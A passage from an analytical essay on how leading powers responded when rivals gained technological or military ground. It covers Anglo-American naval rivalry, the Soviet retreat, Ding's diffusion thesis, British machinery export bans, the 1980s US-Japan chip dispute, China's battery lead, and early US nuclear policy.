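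Britain gave up its alliance with Japan and a naval supremacy it had held for more than a century. Schake (2017), in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, stresses that the United States was threatening an arms race that could have bankrupted Britain. The British argued that an empire on three oceans needed more ships, but they could not persuade President Warren Harding's government. The United States did make a substantial concession in return by scrapping or converting most of the big ships it was building, although American public support for the programme was already weakening. In Schake's account, Harding exchanged ships he might not have been able to finish for equality with the leading naval power.

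Britain found equality hard to accept in practice. The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to close that gap. Britain wanted seventy cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. The Americans, who had few overseas bases, wanted fewer, larger ships with eight-inch guns. The talks collapsed without agreement after six weeks. Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, wrote to his colleagues that everyone knew war with the United States was not unthinkable. Congress then authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers, and at London in 1930 Britain accepted a limit of fifty cruisers and rough equality in total tonnage. The Americans accepted a limit of eighteen heavy cruisers against Britain's fifteen.

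### Radar, the atomic bomb and Suez

In 1940 Britain did more than tolerate American strength. It gave the United States technologies in which Britain led. France had fallen, and a German invasion seemed imminent. In September a mission organised by the scientist Sir Henry Tizard took some of Britain's most secret inventions to North America. The most valuable was the cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Harry Boot had built at Birmingham University earlier that year. It produced radio waves about ten centimetres long at roughly a thousand times the power of the best American valves. With it, engineers could make radar sets small enough for aircraft and precise enough to detect a surfaced submarine. The mission also brought information on jet engines and atomic bomb research.

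Tizard persuaded a reluctant Churchill to offer the secrets without demanding anything specific in exchange. The Americans still refused to hand over their Norden bombsight, which the British wanted. But Britain could not manufacture enough of the new equipment, and the United States had spare factories, engineers and money. Within weeks, American scientists set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which designed about half the radar the Allies used in the war. Britain gave up a lead in invention to get access to American production, and it would have been much less willing to do so without the German threat.

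The United States did little to return the favour over nuclear weapons. British scientists joined the American bomb project under an agreement that Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt signed at Quebec in 1943, and a year later the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Congress did not know about these promises. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country. The new leading power was now denying the technology even to its closest ally. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. In 1948 Britain gave up the veto over American use of the bomb that it had obtained at Quebec, and got only limited technical exchanges in return.

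Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but it could no longer fight a major war against American wishes. In 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France secretly arranged with Israel to retake it by force. President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the attack. As Britain's currency reserves drained away, his government refused to support the pound and blocked Britain from borrowing from the International Monetary Fund. Britain agreed to a ceasefire the day after its paratroopers landed. Once it had promised to withdraw, it received IMF support worth about $1.3 billion, and its troops had left by Christmas. It had given up control of the canal and much of its freedom to act alone. A review in *Providence* suggests Suez as a plausible end point for the transition from British to American leadership, but notes that Britain had already been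 living in a largely American-made world for some time.

Britain regained nuclear cooperation with the United States less than two years later. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower became keen to pool Western science. Britain exploded a true hydrogen bomb the following month. In July 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed a defence agreement the next day. The American refusal to share had slowed Britain down and cost it a great deal of money, but a state that had already built the weapon was a more useful partner and had less to learn from American secrets.

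### Why Britain did not fight

Schake attributes the peaceful transition to a temporary similarity between Britain and the United States. Britain extended the vote to more people during the nineteenth century, so its governments had to pay more attention to a public with many ties to America. The United States conquered the West, acquired overseas territories, and began to behave like an ordinary great power. By the 1890s each country saw the other as similar to itself and different from everyone else, and British leaders could see American strength as adding to their own. Schake thinks this feeling had largely faded by about 1920, and that the British realized they had been wrong to assume a powerful America would behave as Britain had. The peace therefore depended on an unusual coincidence, and she expects future transitions to be more dangerous.

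The German threat is a simpler explanation for most of these events. Britain could not risk confronting the United States while Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea. This explains the withdrawal of ships from American waters after 1904 well, and the Tizard Mission even better. It also fits the 1920s, when Germany had lost its fleet and Anglo-American relations got worse. But it does not fit the start of the period, in January 1896, when Germany had not yet passed its first navy law and Britain's naval planners worried mainly about France and Russia. A broader explanation, that Britain had too many possible enemies, works better. The United States was the one it could least risk fighting and had the least reason to fear at home.

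Political likeness may still explain why British leaders found these concessions bearable and did not expect Americans to use the canal or a larger navy against them. It is a weaker explanation of British policy in general. Britain discussed an alliance with Germany between 1898 and 1901, allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with tsarist Russia in 1907, though none of these governments resembled its own. Nor did Britain and America obviously become less alike after 1920. Britain extended the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928, yet the quarrel at Geneva came between these two reforms. Schake can reply that the feeling of being uniquely alike mattered more than the institutions, but this feeling is hard to measure separately from the good relations it is supposed to explain.

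The economic historian Patrick O'Brien denies that there was a succession. In his view, Britain had the largest navy and empire in the nineteenth century but never dominated other states as the United States has since 1941. The victors over Napoleon wanted a balance of power in Europe and did not look to Britain to run the world. O'Brien also argues that London had consistently appeased Washington long before the 1890s, in disputes over Texas, Oregon and the American Civil War. If so, British decline explains less about Venezuela and the canal than is usually thought.

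He overstates how consistent this appeasement was. In 1861, when an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer, Britain sent troops to Canada and demanded the men's release, and President Abraham Lincoln let them go. No British government made a comparable threat after 1896. O'Brien's point about domination is harder to answer, and it limits what we can infer from the case about the United States. Britain gave up naval supremacy and considerable influence, but it had no worldwide system of alliances to lose, so an American government facing a Chinese lead would have much more at stake.

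### The Soviet retreat, 1985–91

The Soviet Union never led the world economically, but it gave up more than Britain had, and much faster. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Soviet economic growth had been slowing for well over a decade, and the country was far behind in electronics. From the late 1960s the government had built copies of IBM computers in place of many of its own designs, and the copies appeared years after the originals. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff until 1984, warned that precise, computer-guided conventional weapons would soon rival the effects of small nuclear ones. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution.

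Gorbachev first tried to speed up growth at home, then began to reduce the cost of the rivalry. In December 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. A year later he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for the West to do the same. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. When the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that autumn, he did not send the army to save them. In 1990 he agreed to let a united Germany belong to NATO, and received about 15 billion marks in German grants and credits.

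Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that economic and technological decline drove the Soviet retreat. They estimate that defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, several times the American share, and subsidies to Eastern Europe added to the burden. Their more original argument is that isolation from foreign companies held back Soviet technology. Western and Japanese firms increasingly shared research and spread production across countries, so each could draw on the discoveries and money of many others. The Soviet Union had to do nearly everything within its own bloc, partly because Western export controls kept out advanced equipment, and it fell further behind every year as technology became more expensive and complicated. To get access to Western technology and investment, it had to end the rivalry with the West.

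Brooks and Wohlforth also cite testimony from Soviet officials who disliked Gorbachev's concessions. Many generals and party conservatives agreed that the country could not go on as before, and they had no affordable alternative. If even Gorbachev's opponents felt the pressure, his personal beliefs matter less to the explanation.

Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that the same pressure could have led another leader to tighten discipline at home and keep up the military competition for years. He traces Gorbachev's "new thinking" to scholars and officials who had come to admire Western societies after Stalin's death in 1953, through travel, foreign books and work in research institutes. Even before the economic crisis became acute, they wanted their country to join the wider world. Gorbachev listened to them and promoted them. English distrusts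 the conservatives' later claims that they too had favoured retreat, since several of them had resisted it at the time.

The timing favours English on one important point, because economic pressure alone does not explain why Soviet policy changed so sharply within three years of Gorbachev's appointment. Growth was already slowing when Leonid Brezhnev sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979 and when Yuri Andropov's government walked out of arms talks in 1983. But the reforming intellectuals had held their views since the 1960s without much effect on foreign policy, and the mounting costs helped to get them a hearing. Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim that decline determined every decision. Their argument better explains why some kind of retrenchment was likely than why Gorbachev let Eastern Europe go without using force.

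The case also shows a problem with statistics on retrenchment. Ma identifies the Soviet Union of 1987 as one of two belligerent outliers, yet its government was about to begin one of the largest peaceful withdrawals in modern history. The withdrawal did not bring recovery, since the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The conservatives who briefly seized power in Moscow that August to stop the breakup told foreign governments that they would honour Gorbachev's international agreements. This fits Brooks and Wohlforth's claim that his opponents had no rival foreign policy, though by then they could no longer control Eastern Europe.

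## The case that spreading a technology matters more than leading in it

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but it never got computers into ordinary offices and factories on anything like the American scale. Ding (2021) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* that a state's ability to spread a technology does more to decide its rank than its ability to invent one. If so, a leading power can lose the race to invent something, or even lose a whole industry, and still keep its rank.

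### Two accounts of technology and rank

Ding argues against an older account based on leading sectors, new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did around 1800. In that account, the country whose firms make the main breakthroughs nearly monopolizes such an industry for a time and can charge high prices abroad. The profits help pay for research, a navy and alliances until other countries learn the technique. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will guard its inventions closely and treat a rival's lead in a new industry as the start of its own decline.

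Ding's alternative starts from general-purpose technologies, which bring their full benefits only when people change many other things to suit them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the electric motor as an example. A factory owner who simply replaced a steam engine with a motor saved little energy, because a single source of power still drove every machine through shafts and belts. The large gains came once factories gave each machine its own motor.

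Changes like these take decades and happen in thousands of workplaces, so they require large numbers of competent engineers who know the standard methods and can adapt them to a particular mill or office, not just a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the education and training that produce such people "skill infrastructure". A country that has more of it gets more out of each general-purpose technology, whoever invented it, and its productivity gradually pulls ahead. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said productivity matters so much because economic power is the easiest kind of power to convert into other kinds, including military strength.

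The two accounts make different predictions, which historians can check.

| | Leading sectors | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What the winner does best | Invents first and keeps the profits | Adopts most widely |
| Where growth happens | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| Whose skills matter most | Leading scientists and inventors | Ordinary engineers and mechanics |

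Using a technology can matter much more to an economy than selling it, as a rough calculation shows. In 1986 the world bought about $26 billion of semiconductors, equal to roughly 0.6 per cent of American output. A country that made all of those chips and kept a fifth of the price as profit would have earned a profit equal to only about 0.1 per cent of American output. But if wider use of computers adds half a percentage point to a country's growth every year, its economy will be about 10 per cent bigger after twenty years than it would otherwise be.

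### Britain, America and Japan

Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In the first, inventors produced the famous cotton-spinning machines between the 1760s and the 1780s. If profits from cotton had carried Britain to first place, its economy should have surged soon afterwards. Ding finds that the surge came later, which fits the slow spread of cheap iron into machinery, tools and construction. He gives much of the credit to Britain's large pool of skilled mechanics, some of whom trained at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Iron and steam power appear on his lists of candidates for both kinds of technology, which makes the test less clean. The case therefore depends on when and how widely the gains appeared, and historians still argue about both.

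In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists in the world and came to dominate the market for synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the most productive large economy. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a *New Yorker* article by Chang Che that Princeton University Press quotes. Ding attributes America's rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers of average ability, who Ding thinks mattered more than Germany's star scientists.

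Japan is the sharpest test because the leading-sector account predicts that it would overtake the United States, which it never did. From 1960 to 1990, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's, and its firms came to dominate production of important electronic goods. But in the 1990s it stopped catching up with the United States in productivity and income per person. Ding finds that American businesses adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones, that this gap widened during the 1990s, and that American universities did more to broaden the supply of people with computing skills. His later book tests a larger group of countries statistically and finds a link between software engineering training and the spread of computers.

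In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist David Kang doubts that diffusion explains Japan's failure. He argues that Japan had too few people to match the United States and that its governments would not carry out needed reforms. On this view China is a more serious challenger, because with four times America's population it can equal American output at a quarter of the income per person. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 per cent of American income per person and 71 per cent of total output, whereas China's output is now around 65 per cent of America's. He also prefers a measure of power that combines total output with output per person. If the measure multiplies the two, a China that equalled American output with four times the people would score a quarter as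 much as the United States.

Ding's figures show that the Japanese challenge was real, but not that slow diffusion ended it. Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, its banks spent years hiding bad loans, and its working-age population began to shrink. These troubles would have held back growth however many computers its offices had bought. Ding's argument relies heavily on Japan, because it has only three cases and the other two ended as one might have expected under either account.

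Drezner accepts most of the history but questions how useful it is to governments. He objects that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that green technologies might spread more widely than AI. The effects also take so long to appear that a transition is under way decades before anyone can see it. Ding answers that patent records give some early warning, because researchers can count how many fields use the vocabulary of a new technology. That may help a statistician, but patent counts are unlikely to settle whether a country that has just lost an industry has lost something more, which is what its ministers need to know.

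### Whether weapons are different

The main objection to taking comfort from Ding's argument is that a rival can use some technologies to win a war without spreading them through its economy. Britain's magnetron changed the war at sea within a few years of its invention. A state needs considerable industry to build nuclear missiles, but once it has a few hundred, their military value depends little on whether the rest of its economy uses nuclear technology. A productivity lead that takes decades to matter is also little help to a government that may be attacked within a few years.

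Ding and Dafoe reply that this is true of narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, which most research on military innovation is about. They expect general-purpose technologies to affect armed forces much as they affect economies, gradually and through many applications. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, wireless, electric fire control for guns and better propulsion for submarines. It also made civilian factories more productive, so they could make more weapons of every kind. For all of this, the armed forces drew electricians, equipment and power supplies from civilian industry.

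Russia, for example, became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, during its war with Japan, but it had too few electrical firms and engineers to exploit this head start. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, to rule out the possibility that the Russian navy was simply bad at adopting anything new. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, which suggests that the weakness lay in its electrical industry. The comparison is well chosen, but it covers only two countries and so cannot establish a general rule.

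Other scholars think general-purpose technologies spread to weaker states quickly, because private firms develop them and they are fairly cheap to adopt, so military gaps should close. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to persist or grow if one side has a much stronger civilian industry. On their view, a leading power with such an industry would probably keep its military advantage even if a rival made the key discovery. Its industry would not protect it against a rival that got a decisive narrow weapon first. Whether AGI would be more like electricity or like such a weapon is a separate dispute.

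### Britain's bans on artisans and machinery

Governments have often tried to keep civilian techniques from spreading abroad. In 1719, after the Scottish financier John Law had recruited a large group of British workers for France, Parliament made it a crime to entice artisans abroad. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy (1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans or the export of machinery. By the 1780s a recruiter could be fined £500 and imprisoned for a year, and anyone caught exporting textile machinery risked a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the goods. Artisans who settled abroad could lose their property and their nationality.

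People carried the techniques out of Britain more effectively than smuggled machines did. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, then the most advanced machine for making fine yarn, to Philadelphia, where a local mechanic tried and failed to assemble it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was rewarding people who brought in textile machinery. He sailed for America in 1789 and within about a year had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom while visiting Britain in 1810–11. The historian Frank Garmon recounts that when the English cloth manufacturer Henry Wansey toured American mills in 1794, he found one whose machines local craftsmen had built from British models. By 1788 Pennsylvania had enough machinery to want a monopoly of its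 own, and that year it passed a two-year law against exporting the machines.

France shows even more clearly how much depended on ordinary skill. In 1817, when Britain was perhaps thirty-five years ahead in iron-making, the engineer Georges Dufaud visited the largest ironworks in South Wales. He had been in the first class of the École polytechnique, France's elite engineering school, and understood what he saw. He still had to hire about fifty British workers, at wages his family thought outrageous, to set up the process in France, because French ironworkers were less experienced and skilled and so wasted more fuel and metal.

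Officials could do little to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving Britain. Customs men at a busy port could not tell a skilled mechanic from a labourer, and fishing boats carried machine parts across the Channel in disguised packages. The Board of Trade also weakened the rules by licensing exports, including steam engines. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from the Board's records that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

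In 1824 Parliament legalised the emigration of artisans but kept the restrictions on exporting machinery. A Manchester machine-builder could now lawfully move to Rouen and build machines there that he could not ship from home. The two industries most affected disagreed about the restrictions. Cotton manufacturers feared foreign competition and insisted that foreigners could not copy a machine properly without a full-size example. London engineers, who wanted to sell machines, told a parliamentary committee that the French needed only drawings. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in the 1830s that the law sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of machine users.

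In 1826 Manchester's machine-makers and their workmen petitioned Parliament against the ban on exporting machinery. The radical MP Joseph Hume presented their petitions, as recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*. The machine-makers had foreign orders worth £20,000 that they could not fill, while unemployed workmen were signing up with agents from France to make the same goods there. Another member, Pascoe Grenfell, recalled that when Britain stopped sending France copper sheathing for ships, the French built their own factories, one of which had become a formidable competitor. Hume believed that Britain could supply the whole world with machinery if the law allowed it. Parliament lifted the ban in 1843, when Gladstone was running the Board of Trade.

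Britain was well ahead throughout, so the bans show how a leader protects its own lead, not how it responds to a rival's. They probably delayed some foreign firms, but nobody can say by how much, because war, cheap British coal and the shortage of skilled workers abroad also held those firms back. The leakage doesn't seem to be why Britain lost its rank. New England got its cotton mills from men like Slater and Lowell, but in Ding's account America overtook Britain mainly through machine tools and interchangeable manufacture, which Americans developed largely on their own.

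### Japan's lead in memory chips

The United States was in a different position in the 1980s because Japan had passed it in dynamic random-access memory chips (DRAMs), which hold the data a computer is working on. American firms invented DRAMs, but their share of the world market fell from about 70 per cent in 1978 to about 20 per cent in 1986, when Japanese firms had about 75 per cent. Intel, which had made its name with DRAMs, stopped producing them in 1985. American companies accused Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling below cost, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan.

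The United States and Japan signed the five-year Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. The United States suspended its dumping cases, and Japan promised to monitor its exporters' costs and prices to keep them from selling chips below fair value in America or other countries. Japan also agreed to help foreign companies sell more chips to Japanese buyers. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from about 9 per cent. The American government treated this as a promise, but the Japanese government said it had only noted the industry's hope.

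In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers, colour televisions and power tools, because he had decided that Japan was not keeping to its chip agreement with the United States. He exempted chips because American computer makers needed them. He lifted some of the tariffs later that year, after Japanese companies stopped dumping chips in other countries, and the rest ended with a new agreement in 1991. Fujitsu had dropped its plan to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild in March 1987, after members of Reagan's cabinet objected.

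The government also funded Sematech, a research consortium that fourteen American companies formed in 1987. The Pentagon gave it roughly $100 million a year, which the members matched, and it concentrated on improving manufacturing methods and equipment. In February 1987, a Pentagon advisory board had warned that American forces relied on superior electronics, that these relied on advanced chips, and that only companies making chips in huge volumes could stay at the forefront. The board saw DRAMs as the product that gave companies practice in high-volume production. It was raising the military objection to Ding's argument decades before he wrote, and applying it to a part found in ordinary office computers.

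Economists still disagree about what these measures achieved. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market passed 20 per cent at the end of 1992, and American firms regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. But the American firms recovered mainly through microprocessors, which Intel had chosen to concentrate on before the agreement. DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988, so American computer makers paid more and Japanese producers earned large profits. Higher prices also helped South Korea's Samsung, which became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. In a 1996 study of Sematech, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that its members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. The members may have stopped duplicating one another's work, or public money may have replaced what they would have spent anyway.

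The American government did not accept Japan's lead in 1986, but it also did not try to cut off Japanese chipmakers' access to technology, which would have been an extraordinary step against an ally that depended on American protection. A few years later, Americans largely gave up on memory. In 1989 seven companies planned a joint venture, U.S. Memories, to mass-produce DRAMs. It collapsed in January 1990 because computer makers would not invest enough, and Washington did not rescue it. The United States lost most of the DRAM market and still led the world in computing, as Ding's account predicts, though very few officials in 1987 would have expected that.

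### The leads that China already holds

China's civilian leads raise the same question on a larger scale. The best-known count comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a government-backed think tank. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) reports that China ranked first in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the previous edition. In 2003–07, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies then listed, according to Coughter, and China led in three, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. ASPI also sees a high risk of Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies, a rating it gives when a country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

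For these figures, ASPI takes the most-cited tenth of research papers on each technology over five years and ranks countries by how many they produced. The Strategist says this measures research effort and points towards future strength, not a country's present level. Companies that keep their best work secret will score poorly. Natural language processing, the field behind AI chatbots, is one of the three areas where China has just taken the lead, although American companies still have the most capable models. "Monopoly" is also a strong word for a lead in published research, which any rival can read. The numbers do show where China has trained people and spent money, but The Cipher Brief goes too far when it treats the earlier count of 66 as a foundation for putting AI to use across the economy.

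China's lead in batteries and electric cars extends to production and use. By 2024 its factories made about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and around 70 per cent of its electric cars. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, supplied more than half of the batteries in new electric vehicles. Much of this success depends on lithium iron phosphate, a cheap battery material that researchers at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s. A123 Systems, an American company that made these batteries with the help of federal grants, went bankrupt in 2012, and the US government then allowed a Chinese car-parts company to buy most of the business. Etel Solingen and Xinyue Wei, writing in Drezner and colleagues, ask why leading powers so readily let technology spread to rivals, as the United States did with China for several decades.

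American policy has since become much stricter. In September 2024 President Joe Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 per cent, although hardly any were on sale in the United States, and the tariff on Chinese electric-car batteries from 7.5 to 25 per cent. A rule issued in January 2025 bans internet-connected cars with Chinese software from the 2027 model year and those with Chinese communications hardware from the 2030 model year. Congress has barred the Pentagon from buying batteries from CATL, BYD and four other Chinese companies from October 2027. It also ended the federal tax credit for electric-car buyers in September 2025. Solingen and Wei regard American efforts to hold back renewable energy as a political barrier to diffusion. If batteries prove to be a general-purpose technology, such barriers will slow their spread in the United States, which by Ding's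 account does more damage than falling behind in exports.

Most of these measures keep Chinese products out of the United States without taking anything away from Chinese industry. BYD can still sell cars in Brazil or Europe, and in 2025 it sold more battery-electric cars worldwide than Tesla. Ford has licensed CATL's technology for a battery plant in Michigan. The United States has therefore accepted China's lead only in the sense that it is not trying to destroy that lead, and it still refuses to let its own market or armed forces depend on Chinese industry. The licence and the subsidies for American battery plants are attempts to catch up, so the government has not accepted second place permanently.

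The United States treated Huawei differently. By 2019 the Chinese company was the world's largest maker of mobile-network equipment and a leader in 5G, then the latest generation of mobile networks. The United States feared that China could use Huawei's equipment for spying or sabotage. It restricted the company's access to American technology in May 2019, and a year later it stopped foreign factories that used American equipment from making Huawei's most advanced chips. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 per cent in 2021, mostly because its smartphone business collapsed. These restrictions aimed to deny a rival its lead in a civilian technology, and the United States later used the same method to restrict AI chips.

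Part of the difference is that Huawei needed chips that nobody could make without American tools. The United States has no comparable leverage over battery makers. China refines most of the world's battery-grade graphite, and in July 2025 it restricted exports of techniques for making advanced battery materials. The United States may therefore be showing restraint over batteries as much because it lacks the means to act as because it judges China's lead to be harmless.

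## What the United States did when rivals gained nuclear weapons and missiles

Unlike Chinese batteries, Soviet nuclear weapons threatened the survival of the United States. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union and later China then acquired weapons that could kill millions of Americans. If leading powers fight to keep a military advantage, we would expect the United States to have fought to keep this one. Its rivals were usually catching up, though the Soviet Union launched the first long-range missile and the first satellite in 1957, and had more missile launchers than the United States by 1972. The United States never attacked either country's nuclear programme, although some officials in every administration from Truman's to Lyndon Johnson's wanted to consider it.

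### The Baruch Plan

The United States first offered, on conditions, to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed an international body that would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs. The committee's advisers doubted that inspectors could police such plants if individual countries ran them, because the same plant can make material for power stations or bombs. If countries were barred from running these plants, the discovery of a nationally run plant would prove cheating.

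Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, took a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version added that no great power could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the new authority was working, and it would release its nuclear knowledge in stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and arrange to check compliance later. He also wanted to keep the veto.

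Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs and could stop the process at any stage. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would disarm with no way to know whether anyone else was building a bomb. Neither government could guarantee that it would keep its side of the bargain once the other had acted. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition.

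A different sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he was unlikely to halt it in return for a promise from a country that would still know how to make bombs after destroying its own. The United States risked little by making the offer, since it kept its nine or so bombs throughout the talks.

### The debate over preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. The historian Marc Trachtenberg documents in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) how common this view was among officers, scientists, politicians and journalists. Gentile also finds that the idea became widespread after 1945, though leaders often advocated it cryptically because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Churchill, then out of office, also told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should threaten to destroy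 Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left eastern Germany.

While it alone had nuclear weapons, the United States could not be sure of winning a war against the Soviet Union. It had about fifty bombs in 1948, and specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile overrun western Europe. Washington also thought it had more time. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

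The test made the debate more urgent. Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the small team that wrote NSC-68, a new national strategy. According to the *NSC-68* chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. Nitze's team nevertheless rejected preventive war and recommended a large military build-up instead. The team argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and predicted that bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from dominating most of Europe and Asia.

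The Truman administration publicly rejected calls for preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators in a broadcast. By then the Korean War had begun, and American defence spending rose from about $13 billion a year to about $50 billion within three years.

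In private, American officials continued to consider preventive war. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. The following year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok after they had won. In January 1955 he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war.

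By that time, the likely losses from a war had risen. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article on Soviet policy, dates the first Soviet aircraft that could bomb America to 1954. In terms of the commitment-problem model, the United States had a good chance of winning early on but expected heavy losses, mostly in Europe, and the expected losses then grew faster than the case for acting. The moral objections look sincere, but one cannot tell how much they would have counted if the expected losses had been small, because they never were. Trachtenberg adds that the military balance affected policy even without an attack. In his account, the government felt weak in the winter of 1950–51 and avoided widening the Korean War, then became readier to threaten escalation once its build-up had taken effect.

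### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October. Its rockets were more powerful than American ones. In December, the United States first tried to launch a satellite, but the rocket rose about a metre and exploded on live television. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged foreigners to think that his factories were mass-producing missiles.

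Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have a large lead in missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that it would probably have its first ten ICBMs ready in 1959 and could have 500 two or three years later. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found few signs of deployment, but he did not want to reveal what they had photographed. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and the Soviet Union seems to have had only about half a dozen.

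Eisenhower spent less than his critics wanted. An expert panel under H. Rowan Gaither proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. In January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more for defence. That year he also created NASA and signed an education act worth about $1 billion over four years, much of it for training in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Kennedy did much more, adding about $6 billion to the defence budget in 1961 and committing the country to landing on the Moon, which eventually cost about $25 billion. The armed forces ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles.

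The United States copied and outspent the Soviet Union, as Britain had done when France built its ironclads. But Britain knew what the French were building, while Americans spent heavily to close a missile gap that did not exist. The Soviet bluff about missiles also hurt the Soviet Union. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for that weakness cheaply.

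### Planning an attack on China's nuclear programme

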